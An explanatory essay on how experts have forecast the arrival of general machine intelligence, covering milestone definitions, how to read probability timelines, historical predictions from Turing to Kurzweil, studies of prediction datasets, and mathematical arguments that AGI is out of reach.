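# How experts have dated the arrival of general machine intelligence, and what revised dates say about earlier research

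## What exactly are experts dating when they forecast general machine intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Since 1950, researchers have tried to estimate when it will arrive, and their dates vary widely. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 researchers, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) estimated an even chance that machines will be able to do every human job by 2116. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would likely arrive during 2027. Some of that gap is real disagreement, but a good deal of it comes from people dating different events.

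A few technical terms recur in nearly every forecast, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines most of them in its glossary. Today's general-purpose systems are neural networks, programs that are made of layers of connected nodes and learn by adjusting the strength of the connections. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in this learning. A scaling law is a regular relationship between inputs such as compute or data and the resulting performance. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for comparing systems. An AI agent is a system that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal, with little or no human supervision.

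### Reading a timeline

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated milestone. Forecasters usually draw it as a cumulative curve, whose height at each year is the probability that the milestone will have arrived by then.

Suppose a forecaster gives general machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2029, 50% by 2036 and 90% by 2070. Her median year is 2036. She assigns 40 percentage points to the seven years before it, or almost six points a year, and another 40 to the 34 years after it, or little more than one point a year. She therefore thinks arrival is much more likely in any given year of the early 2030s than in any given year of the 2050s, and she leaves a 10% chance that it comes after 2070 or never. A second forecaster who gives 10% by 2034, 50% by 2036 and 90% by 2039 has the same median year, but he would be astonished by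 arrival in 2029. A news story that reports only "2036" for both leaves out how differently they spread their probabilities.

Real timelines can be just as lopsided. Eli Lifland is a researcher at the AI Futures Project, a small group that builds forecasting models. In the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he gave his own forecast for the full automation of coding, with a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. His 50% date is five years after his 10% date but more than fifty years before his 90% date. He has since revised these dates.

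Surveys add another kind of spread because respondents disagree with one another. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, and averaged the curves. The average combines each expert's own uncertainty with the differences between experts, and may not show which is which. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the individual curves for the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100. He found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%, so few of them hold a view close to an average in the middle. He recommends reporting two points on the curve and the range of opinion instead of the median year. When he combined the survey's two questions about human-level AI, the median expert gave a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103, while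 the middle half of experts ranged from 1% to 60% on the earlier date.

### Six milestones, from narrow to broad

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI in circulation. The AI Futures Project has largely stopped using the term and instead dates three narrower milestones, which are the Automated Coder (as worded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and the Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on a standing panel known as LEAP, gives a precise definition of AGI itself. Grace and colleagues use two milestones in their surveys, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and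 full automation of labor (FAOL).

| Milestone | AI reaches it when | Work covered |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Coding |
| SAR | a company would prefer it, as its whole research staff, to the world's best human researchers working without AI | AI research |
| AGI (LEAP) | a system on sale beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Desk work |
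| TED-AI | it matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | All mental work |
| HLMI | unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | All tasks, physical ones included |
| FAOL | machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people | All occupations |

The two narrowest milestones are defined by a choice between a team with no humans and a team with no AI. A company that has just reached the Automated Coder may still employ programmers and benefit from them, but if it had to choose, it would give them up before its AI. SAR adds what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. Neither milestone requires an AI that is any good at law or nursing. Forecasters care about them because an AI that does AI research might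 bring the broader milestones closer, though how much closer is disputed.

Neither LEAP's AGI nor TED-AI requires physical work, and their order in the table is approximate. LEAP sets the lower human standard, a very good professional instead of the best one, and allows failure on one task in ten. It also adds two conditions that have little to do with ability. The system must be commercially available, which excludes models that a company keeps to itself, and the forecast is for the year in which more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The AI Futures Project's rougher test for TED-AI is whether the system could automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare.

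The definitions set different limits on cost, and these deserve more attention than they usually get. HLMI must be cheaper than people, LEAP's AGI may cost up to five times as much as people, and the Automated Coder in the December 2025 model may use up to 5% of its company's computing power. A machine that can do a task, but at very high cost, would therefore meet only some of these definitions.

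HLMI is also demanding because it covers every task, so a single task that machines couldn't yet do, perhaps plumbing in old houses, would delay its arrival. Sarma and colleagues note that an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same name for machines that carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. That is a far lower bar, so dates for "HLMI" from the two surveys are not directly comparable.

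FAOL is last in the table because respondents date it last, with a median year of 2116, compared with 2047 for HLMI. It is not obvious that FAOL should come later, since occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Grace and colleagues make the same point and do not know what explains the gap.

### Possible, in use, and felt in the economy

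Both survey questions included an instruction to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. For the narrower tasks in the same survey, Grace and colleagues defined "feasible" to mean that one of the best-funded laboratories could get the task done within a year if it chose to. On this reading, truck driving could become fully automatable while every truck driver still had a job. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which contradicts the survey's wording. Some respondents may have made the same mistake, which Grace and colleagues offer as one possible reason for the late dates.

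The RAND review distinguishes between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when people widely use it, and when it shows up in productivity or employment. Computer scientists tend to forecast the first of these and economists the last. Sarma and colleagues imagine a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. The two could agree on every fact if both expect a laboratory to have the system in 2030 and firms to need another fifteen years to rebuild their work around it. Someone who sees only the two dates would mistake the economist for a sceptic about AI.

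The length of that gap is uncertain. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release, and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment.

Other people use "timelines" for even later events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several, including human extinction and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A date for one of these events depends on beliefs about both when AI will have certain abilities and what it would do with them.

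### The conditions attached to a date

Many forecasts are conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in giving their 2027 dates. Grace and colleagues told respondents to the HLMI question, but not the FAOL question, to assume that human science continues without major disruption. Mowshowitz points out that the dates move later if companies or governments agree to hold back.

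An unconditional forecast is the average of the conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely each condition is. For example, someone might give a 60% chance of SAR by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down and a 20% chance if somebody does. If they think a slowdown is 25% likely, their unconditional forecast is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%. A colleague who makes the same conditional forecasts but thinks a slowdown is 75% likely gets 30%.

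LEAP's date for AGI is conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if so, a 50% chance that this happens by 2050. Together, these imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens sometime between 2050 and 2065, when the conditional chance reaches 75%. This is a rough calculation, since multiplying the medians from two separate questions need not give the median overall probability. Summarizing these answers as "experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore puts the date several years too early.

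### Who counts as an expert

Three groups supply most of the dates, and each lacks some relevant knowledge or skill. The largest group is published researchers. Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published in one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. These researchers know the methods at first hand, but Grace and colleagues warn that they are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting. Publishing a paper also does not give them knowledge of systems that companies have yet to release.

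Company staff do have that view, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much it matters. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, got inside access to the AI company Anthropic for the assessment. It could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check those conclusions. Access did not settle the matter even for METR, which said that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation. Staff also have a financial and reputational stake in the answer.

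Professional forecasters make up the remaining group. Some, such as the AI Futures Project, specialise in AI. Others are superforecasters, people selected for their accurate forecasts of world events, mostly in the near term. Sarma and colleagues doubt that this skill carries over, since in one tournament superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed about AI risk after months of organised debate. No group has a track record of forecasting AGI itself, because it can arrive for the first time only once.

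The groups overlap. LEAP includes scientists and industry leaders as well as economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wrote in December 2025 that private information had pushed him towards somewhat earlier dates, a claim his readers had to take on trust.

### Remaining work and pace

Whatever the milestone, a date depends on how much research and engineering still separates present systems from it and on how fast people and machines are getting through that work:

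years left = remaining work ÷ average pace of progress

We can measure the remaining work in years at some earlier, familiar pace, and call that pace 1. Ten years of work then takes ten years at a pace of 1 and five at a pace of 2. If progress is speeding up, we have to use the average pace over the whole period. For example, if the pace starts at 1 and rises steadily by 1 every year, the same work takes about 3.6 years, at an average pace of 2.8.

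In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) used this relation to check their own scenario. In *AI 2027*, which their group published in April 2025, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at virtually every mental task) during 2027. In February 2026 they found that measured progress was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. Dividing the 2.7 years or so between April 2025 and the end of 2027 by 0.65 gives a little over four years, which moves the scenario's end to mid-2029. They later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, which moves the end to late 2028 by the same calculation.

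The division also helps explain why timelines have such long late tails. If ten years of work remain at the old pace, and that pace is equally likely to halve or double, the work will take either twenty years or five. That is ten years longer than the central guess or five years shorter.

A date can move for more than one reason. Someone who goes from ten years left to five may have found that half the supposed work was unnecessary or already done, or that the work now goes twice as fast. A smaller change in both could give the same result, since seven years of work at 1.4 times the old pace takes five years.

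## How did researchers arrive at dates before there were trends to extrapolate?

The earliest well-known date included both halves of that division. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed an imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. He believed that in about fifty years, a computer storing about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. This is a far lower bar than any of the six milestones above, because a machine could meet it by passing for human in three short conversations out of ten.

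Turing thought that the remaining work was mostly programming. Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the low end, supposed that most of it held visual memories, and concluded that 10⁹ should be enough for the imitation game. Computers already had parts that worked a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he calculated that sixty people could write a billion digits in fifty years if "nothing went into the wastepaper basket". (They would also have to work every day of the year, since 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is about 1.1 billion.) Turing wanted a faster method, which was to write a simple program resembling a child's mind and then teach it, but he didn't estimate how long that would take. His calculation suggests that fifty years was feasible, but it gives little reason to expect that date, and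 he admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his view.

### The founders' dates

Over the next two decades, other pioneers gave nearer dates based on less calculation. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of these forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. The most careful came from I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between 1972 and 1989. This estimate assumed that such a brain would be built within a century, which he thought more likely than not. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years.

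Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, made the most frequently quoted forecast, that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Writers usually date this to 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. He also doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because the same passage expects people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. That doubt may go too far, because people can have a comparative advantage in the jobs where the machines' lead is smallest, even if machines are better at every job. Simon's claim about what machines could do still covers all human work, even though he expected people to keep doing some of it.

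Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, made vaguer predictions that didn't name a year. In 1961, aged 33, he wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, a period that would normally end in the 1990s.

*Life* magazine published a much bolder date. The journalist Brad Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years, so by 1978 at the latest. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. There is good reason to believe him, because Muehlhauser found that Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that Shakey, a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor, could explore the Moon alone for months. Minsky later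 recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take four to four hundred years. But the earliest record of him endorsing that range is from 1981, so his view in 1970 remains uncertain, and the quotation is poor evidence of what AI researchers believed at the time.

Histories of the period suggest that such dates seemed plausible for two reasons. Some researchers thought great chess playing contained the core of human intellect, so a program that mastered chess would have solved most of the problem. Some also expected to learn how people think within a few years. Both beliefs made the remaining work look small, and nobody had yet tried enough of it to see how much there was.

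### The 1972 poll

Dates from famous individuals may not represent the field. Donald Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. They estimated how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence at adult human level. According to Muehlhauser, 27% answered twenty years or less, 32% between twenty and fifty, and 42% more than fifty. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) includes a table of the same poll's results, but its "percentages" add up to only 62 and are probably numbers of people.

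Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, takes the poll's median answer to be fifty years, or 2022, which was further off than the thirty to forty years typical of later surveys. The poll offered only a few widely spaced options, so someone who expected success in 35 years probably had to choose fifty. If the real views of those who chose fifty were spread evenly between twenty and fifty years, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014. Even so, these respondents were much more cautious than Simon or Good had been a decade earlier.

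Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, and that he could only record samples of opinion. After about 1973, the year of the Lighthill report, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Muehlhauser knows of no other survey on the question until 2005.

### Counting operations in the brain

Researchers had a record of hardware progress to extrapolate, though they had none for AI performance. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, had held since the 1960s. To get a date without relying on intuition about AI, a forecaster could estimate how many operations the brain performs each second, extend the trend in computing power until an affordable machine could do as many, and assume that human-level AI would arrive at about that time.

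In 1998, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a well-known estimate of when computers would match the brain's speed. He started from the retina, nervous tissue whose function engineers knew roughly how to copy. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Moravec estimated that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He expected cheap machines to reach this speed in the 2020s.

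A computer that runs a billion instructions a second has to become 100,000 times faster, which takes about 17 doublings. If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, those doublings take 25 years, which puts the date at 2023, counting from 1998.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same argument in 1999 with a higher estimate of the brain's computing power. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, or 200 times Moravec's figure. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, the higher estimate would delay the date by only about eleven years. Kurzweil thought the doublings were speeding up, so he still expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by about 2020. He predicted that a computer would pass the imitation game, now known as the Turing test, by 2029.

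So even a very large error in the brain estimate moves the date by only a decade or so, which is a strength of the argument. Its weakness is that it assumes AI arrives when the hardware does. Both figures cover only the computation for running a mind that already exists. Somebody still has to write the program, or else find a learning method, enough data to learn from, and the extra computing power for training, which Ajeya Cotra later estimated in her biological anchors model. Moravec defended the assumption by arguing that AI programs had improved about as fast as researchers got faster machines. If so, hardware was the bottleneck and the software would keep up, but he was generalising from programs far short of human level.

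Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, describe this as a dispute between "grind" and "insight". Grind is work that money and effort will reliably get done, and people predict it fairly well. Even video games, which need a lot of creative work, are usually not released absurdly late. Insight is much harder to date. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, even though they knew exactly what needed proving. The hardware argument assumes that AI is pure grind, so it needs a separate case that no new ideas are necessary, which Armstrong and Sotala found forecasters often left out. They thought one proposal, scanning a human brain and simulating the scan, did make that case convincingly. McCarthy took the insight side, saying in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins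 first.

### What the collected predictions show

By 2012, enough dates had been published to study as a group. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year by which the predictor put the chance at 50% where there was one, and the median expert's answer where a source reported several people. If someone dated only partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date unchanged.

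This coding loses a good deal of information. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a reanalysis by a research project on the future of AI, points out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably express similar views, but the midpoint rule could put them fifty years apart.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the common joke that AI is always about twenty years away. A date that close makes the forecaster's work seem important, but it is far enough off that nobody will refute it during his career. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, which Armstrong and Sotala called weak evidence for the joke.

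A forecaster can keep predicting that AI is the same number of years away without making a mistake. Suppose she gives AI a 3% chance of arriving in any year, provided it has not arrived already. Her median arrival date is about 23 years away. If ten years pass without AI and she learns nothing else, her median is still about 23 years away. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes the general point that some reasonable beliefs about the date look the same after time has passed.

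Another suspicion, the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts later tested whether older people predict much shorter waits, as the law implies, and found almost no correlation between age and predicted waiting time (−0.017).

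The study's most quoted finding was that expert predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and this turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data contained no column for whether a person was an expert. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", meaning expert intuition without further reasons. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good therefore each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post of the same title, confirmed the error and credited the open data for its discovery. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecasters' actual fields:

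| Forecasters | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

AI Impacts cut the original 95 entries to 65, mainly by removing duplicates, survey summaries and repeated statements by the same person. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for people working specifically on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The last row shows what one and four predictions out of eight would give.

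AGI researchers might give earlier dates because they know more, but people who already expect AGI soon are also more likely to go into the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that this probably makes expert dates too early, perhaps by decades, but concedes that real knowledge could also explain the data. Müller and Bostrom cite two small earlier polls that show how much the dates could depend on who is asked. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, 81% of answers put the simulation of every aspect of human intelligence more than fifty years away or ruled it out. Three years later, 21 people at an AGI conference gave 2045 as the date by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The two polls asked different questions, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

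People with exciting views also have more reason to publish a date. AI Impacts found that dates given in surveys were up to roughly a decade later than those in public statements by similar people. The collection was also narrow. Muehlhauser estimates that about 70% of the forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

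Selection also undermines the comparison with past failures, because predictions with short waiting times fail first. Armstrong and Sotala found that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed looked much like the whole set, and inferred that newer ones probably had the same faults. Suppose that in 1985, 1995 and 2005 equal numbers of people predicted waits of ten, twenty and thirty years. By 2012 the failures would include two ten-year predictions for every twenty-year one, and no thirty-year ones. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter waits than the full set even if forecasters' habits never changed. AI Impacts made a more informative comparison by grouping predictions by when they were made. Those from before and after 2000 had similar waiting times, but all six from before 1980 were shorter than the overall median of thirty years. If each had an even chance of falling below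 the median, the probability of all six doing so would be 1 in 64.

### Why building AI does not teach people to date it

Psychologists had already studied when expert judgment is reliable. Armstrong and Sotala drew on work by James Shanteau, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that experts do well on repeated tasks that give quick feedback, and much worse on unique tasks that don't. Experts also do better when the problem is fairly predictable and can be broken into smaller parts. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred such forecasts she can check whether it rained about 70% of the time.

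An AI researcher gets this kind of practice at building systems. She runs an experiment, sees whether it worked, and tries again, so she may become very good at judging which methods are promising. She can't correct her forecast of general machine intelligence this way, because she may retire before the answer is known, and she can't learn from her daily work whether she is off by twenty years. Armstrong and Sotala thought that forecasting general machine intelligence clearly met only one of the conditions they list, a tolerance for some errors.

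They advised splitting the problem into parts and making interim predictions that come due sooner. Simon had made one in 1957, when he said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and by 1967 the field could see that he had been too optimistic. But even a correct date for chess would have taught him little about general intelligence, since IBM's Deep Blue could only play chess when it beat the world champion in 1997.

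## Did mathematics show that general intelligence is out of reach?

Nobody could measure how much work lay between chess and general intelligence. Some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists tried to prove that the work was enormous, or that no amount of it would be enough. A sound proof would outweigh any poll. If machines could never match people, a forecaster would have to assign all the probability to "never". If the work needed to build them grew fast enough, the date would be too remote to be worth estimating.

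### No learner is best at everything

In the 1990s David Wolpert, partly with William Macready, proved several "no free lunch" theorems. According to these theorems, every learning or search algorithm performs equally well when averaged over all possible problems of some type, with each problem counted equally. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, observe that people often cite the theorems to argue that no general-purpose algorithm exists and that each kind of problem needs its own. If so, the remaining work toward general intelligence would consist of a very large number of separate projects.

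A small example shows how the theorems work. A learner sees whether it rained on two days and has to predict whether it will rain on the third. There are eight possible three-day records. A learner that always predicts the third day will be like the second is right in four of them, and so is one that always predicts a change. No rule can do better, because each two-day history is followed by rain in one record and by a dry day in another.

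Now suppose that the weather changes at most once in three days. This rules out rain-dry-rain and dry-rain-dry, which leaves six possible records. The learner that predicts the third day will be like the second is right in four of them, and the other learner is right in two.

The argument depends on counting every problem equally, and nearly all of those problems are noise. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs are more than twenty bits shorter than that, so fewer than one string in a million has a description that much shorter than itself. The rest have almost no pattern to find, and people couldn't learn them either.

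Lattimore and Hutter replaced the equal weights with weights that favour simple problems, and under these some learners do better than others. Their ideal learner is computable only in the limit, so a computer could approach its answers but there may be no way to tell when it has reached them. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) makes the more practical argument that the learning problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks have inductive biases (built-in preferences for some patterns over others) that suit it. If so, one kind of learner can handle many tasks, and the list of separate projects is much shorter. The theorems can't show how much shorter, because they don't cover which problems the world contains, and they don't imply a date for general intelligence.

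### An ideal agent that no computer can run

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor with a built-in preference for simplicity. It considers every program that would have produced the data so far and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. A 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. After 0101010101, the predictor expects a 0, because the short program that repeats "01" outweighs the others. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended this to an agent, AIXI, that treats every program as a possible world, weights them the same way, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

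AIXI is an exact definition of a very general kind of intelligence, but no computer can calculate its choices. Calculating them would require determining which programs eventually produce the observed data and which run forever, and no procedure can do that for every program.

Hutter also defined a bounded version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of up to *l* bits and runs each for at most *t* operations before every action, so the number of operations per action grows as *t* × 2ˡ. Suppose *l* is 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed characters, and *t* is a thousand operations. One action then takes about 1.3 × 10³³ operations, or forty million years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ a second. Adding ten bits to *l* increases the time to forty billion years. If computing power doubled every two years, it would take two years to add one bit without increasing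 the time per action, and 1,800 years to go from 100-bit programs to 1,000-bit ones.

*t* × 2ˡ is the computing time of one particular method, not a lower bound on the computing time intelligence requires. It would imply a very late date if exhaustive search were the only way to find a good program. But a neural network with a billion 16-bit weights is a string of 16 billion bits, and nobody finds a good one by trying every possible string. Training adjusts the weights together, in small steps that reduce the error. It doesn't guarantee finding the best program, and Hutter's method needs so much computation because it provides that guarantee.

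Legg (2006) asked in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* whether a simple predictor could be very powerful. He measured the complexity of a predictor or a sequence by the length of the shortest program that computes it. His proof constructs, for any predictor, a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of what the predictor outputs, so the predictor is always wrong. The program for this sequence is hardly longer than the predictor, since it only has to run the predictor and flip the result. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must therefore be at least about that complex itself.

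For example, a predictor that always expects the last bit to repeat fails on 010101. If someone adds a rule for alternating bits, the improved version will fail on a slightly more complicated sequence. Legg assumed unlimited data and computing power, so faster machines would not remove the limit. He also showed that some predictors can learn particular sequences vastly more complex than themselves, but not all such sequences.

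Legg's theorem is discouraging for anyone hoping to achieve general intelligence with a single elegant formula. It is much less of an obstacle to training, because people don't have to write the complexity by hand. A fairly short learning program can process a huge collection of text and produce a predictor with billions of learned numbers. Turing similarly planned to write a child-like program and then teach it. The theorem doesn't establish how long the teaching takes. Legg evidently didn't see it as a reason to give up, since in 2010 he co-founded DeepMind, a company that set out to build general intelligence.

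### A proof about learning human behaviour

The most ambitious recent argument concerns learning from human data. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagined an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like machine. Ingenia can use any learning method, present or future, and can draw as many perfect examples of human behaviour as time allows. Each example pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of up to *n* bits, with something a person might do in it. A subset *B*ₛ of the possible behaviours *B* counts as human-like in that situation.

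Ingenia's task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program that fits in the available memory and meets this condition:

probability of a human-like response ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The fraction is the success rate of blind guessing. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 over some fixed power of *n*. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. With 100-bit situations and a margin of 1/*n*², a success rate of 1.01% is enough. Ingenia only has to find such a program with a probability that isn't negligible.

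Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this is intractable, meaning the time required grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. Their argument relies on an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives samples of *n*-bit strings, each with a one-bit label, and must decide whether a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no program of that size does meaningfully better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the puzzle is intractable, given assumptions such as P ≠ NP, the widely held but unproved belief that some problems have answers that are quick to check but slow to find.

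Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could give it the samples from the puzzle, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. They could run it many times, test each program it produced on new samples, and keep the best. If that program clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect predictor would have to exist, and if it didn't, the labels would almost certainly be unpredictable. This procedure would solve the puzzle quickly, but the puzzle has no fast solution, so the fast learning method cannot exist.

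Van Rooij and colleagues expect any system built "within the next few decades or so" to be astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even a single coherent capacity such as language or reasoning. They argue that building the capacities separately wouldn't help, because a fast way to combine them would be a fast way to build the whole. They call today's systems decoys, which look human-like in casual tests but much less so in careful ones.

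Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traced the error to the data. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning with examples that come from people, but their reduction allows examples from any source that a fast program could imitate. A method might learn human behaviour very well and still fail on the labels in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there is no contradiction. The proof does establish that no fast method can learn everything a fast program could imitate, but computer scientists had known this in general terms since the 1980s. Cryptographic functions, which engineers design to look random, are a familiar example of what such a method cannot learn.

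Guerzhoy tests the argument by replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. Every line of the proof stays the same, so it would also imply that computers cannot learn to classify ImageNet, which they were already doing in 2012. A similar substitution would even make it intractable to learn whether an image is brighter or darker than average grey.

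Guerzhoy doubts that human behaviour must include the hard cases, though a defender could argue that it does because people can carry out any algorithm. People have little working memory and do long calculations on paper, and if the training data include the intermediate steps, the learning problem may become much easier. Without those steps, the problem may become unnatural. Nobody can learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key, but that has little to do with whether a machine can think. People may also use only algorithms that are close to known ones, for which code already exists.

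The objection succeeds against the headline claim, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is easy to learn, and Guerzhoy says he hasn't proved that. A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and deal with learners whose inductive biases suit human behaviour, as those of some image-recognition networks suit photographs. A version of his objection appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original proof. Van Rooij and Guest have meanwhile restated the original conclusion in stronger terms, writing that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI this way.

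Even a repaired proof would bear only indirectly on most of the dates forecasters give, because Ingenia has to imitate people, whereas HLMI and the Automated Coder require machines that do the work well. For example, a chess program can beat every grandmaster with moves no human would consider.

### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

An older argument, if it worked, would rule out AI on any digital computer, no matter how people built or trained it. In 1931 Kurt Gödel studied formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules that a machine could apply. For any such system that includes basic arithmetic, he showed how to construct a statement about numbers, G, that is true exactly when the system cannot prove it. If the system is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

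Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, took this to show "that minds cannot be explained as machines". Suppose someone presents a machine as a model of Lucas's mind. The machine is equivalent to a formal system, and it can't prove its own G. Lucas can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, so he can do something the machine can't. The same applies to any other machine presented as a model of his mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that a successful argument of this kind would mean that no machine could have the same cognitive abilities as people, even in principle.

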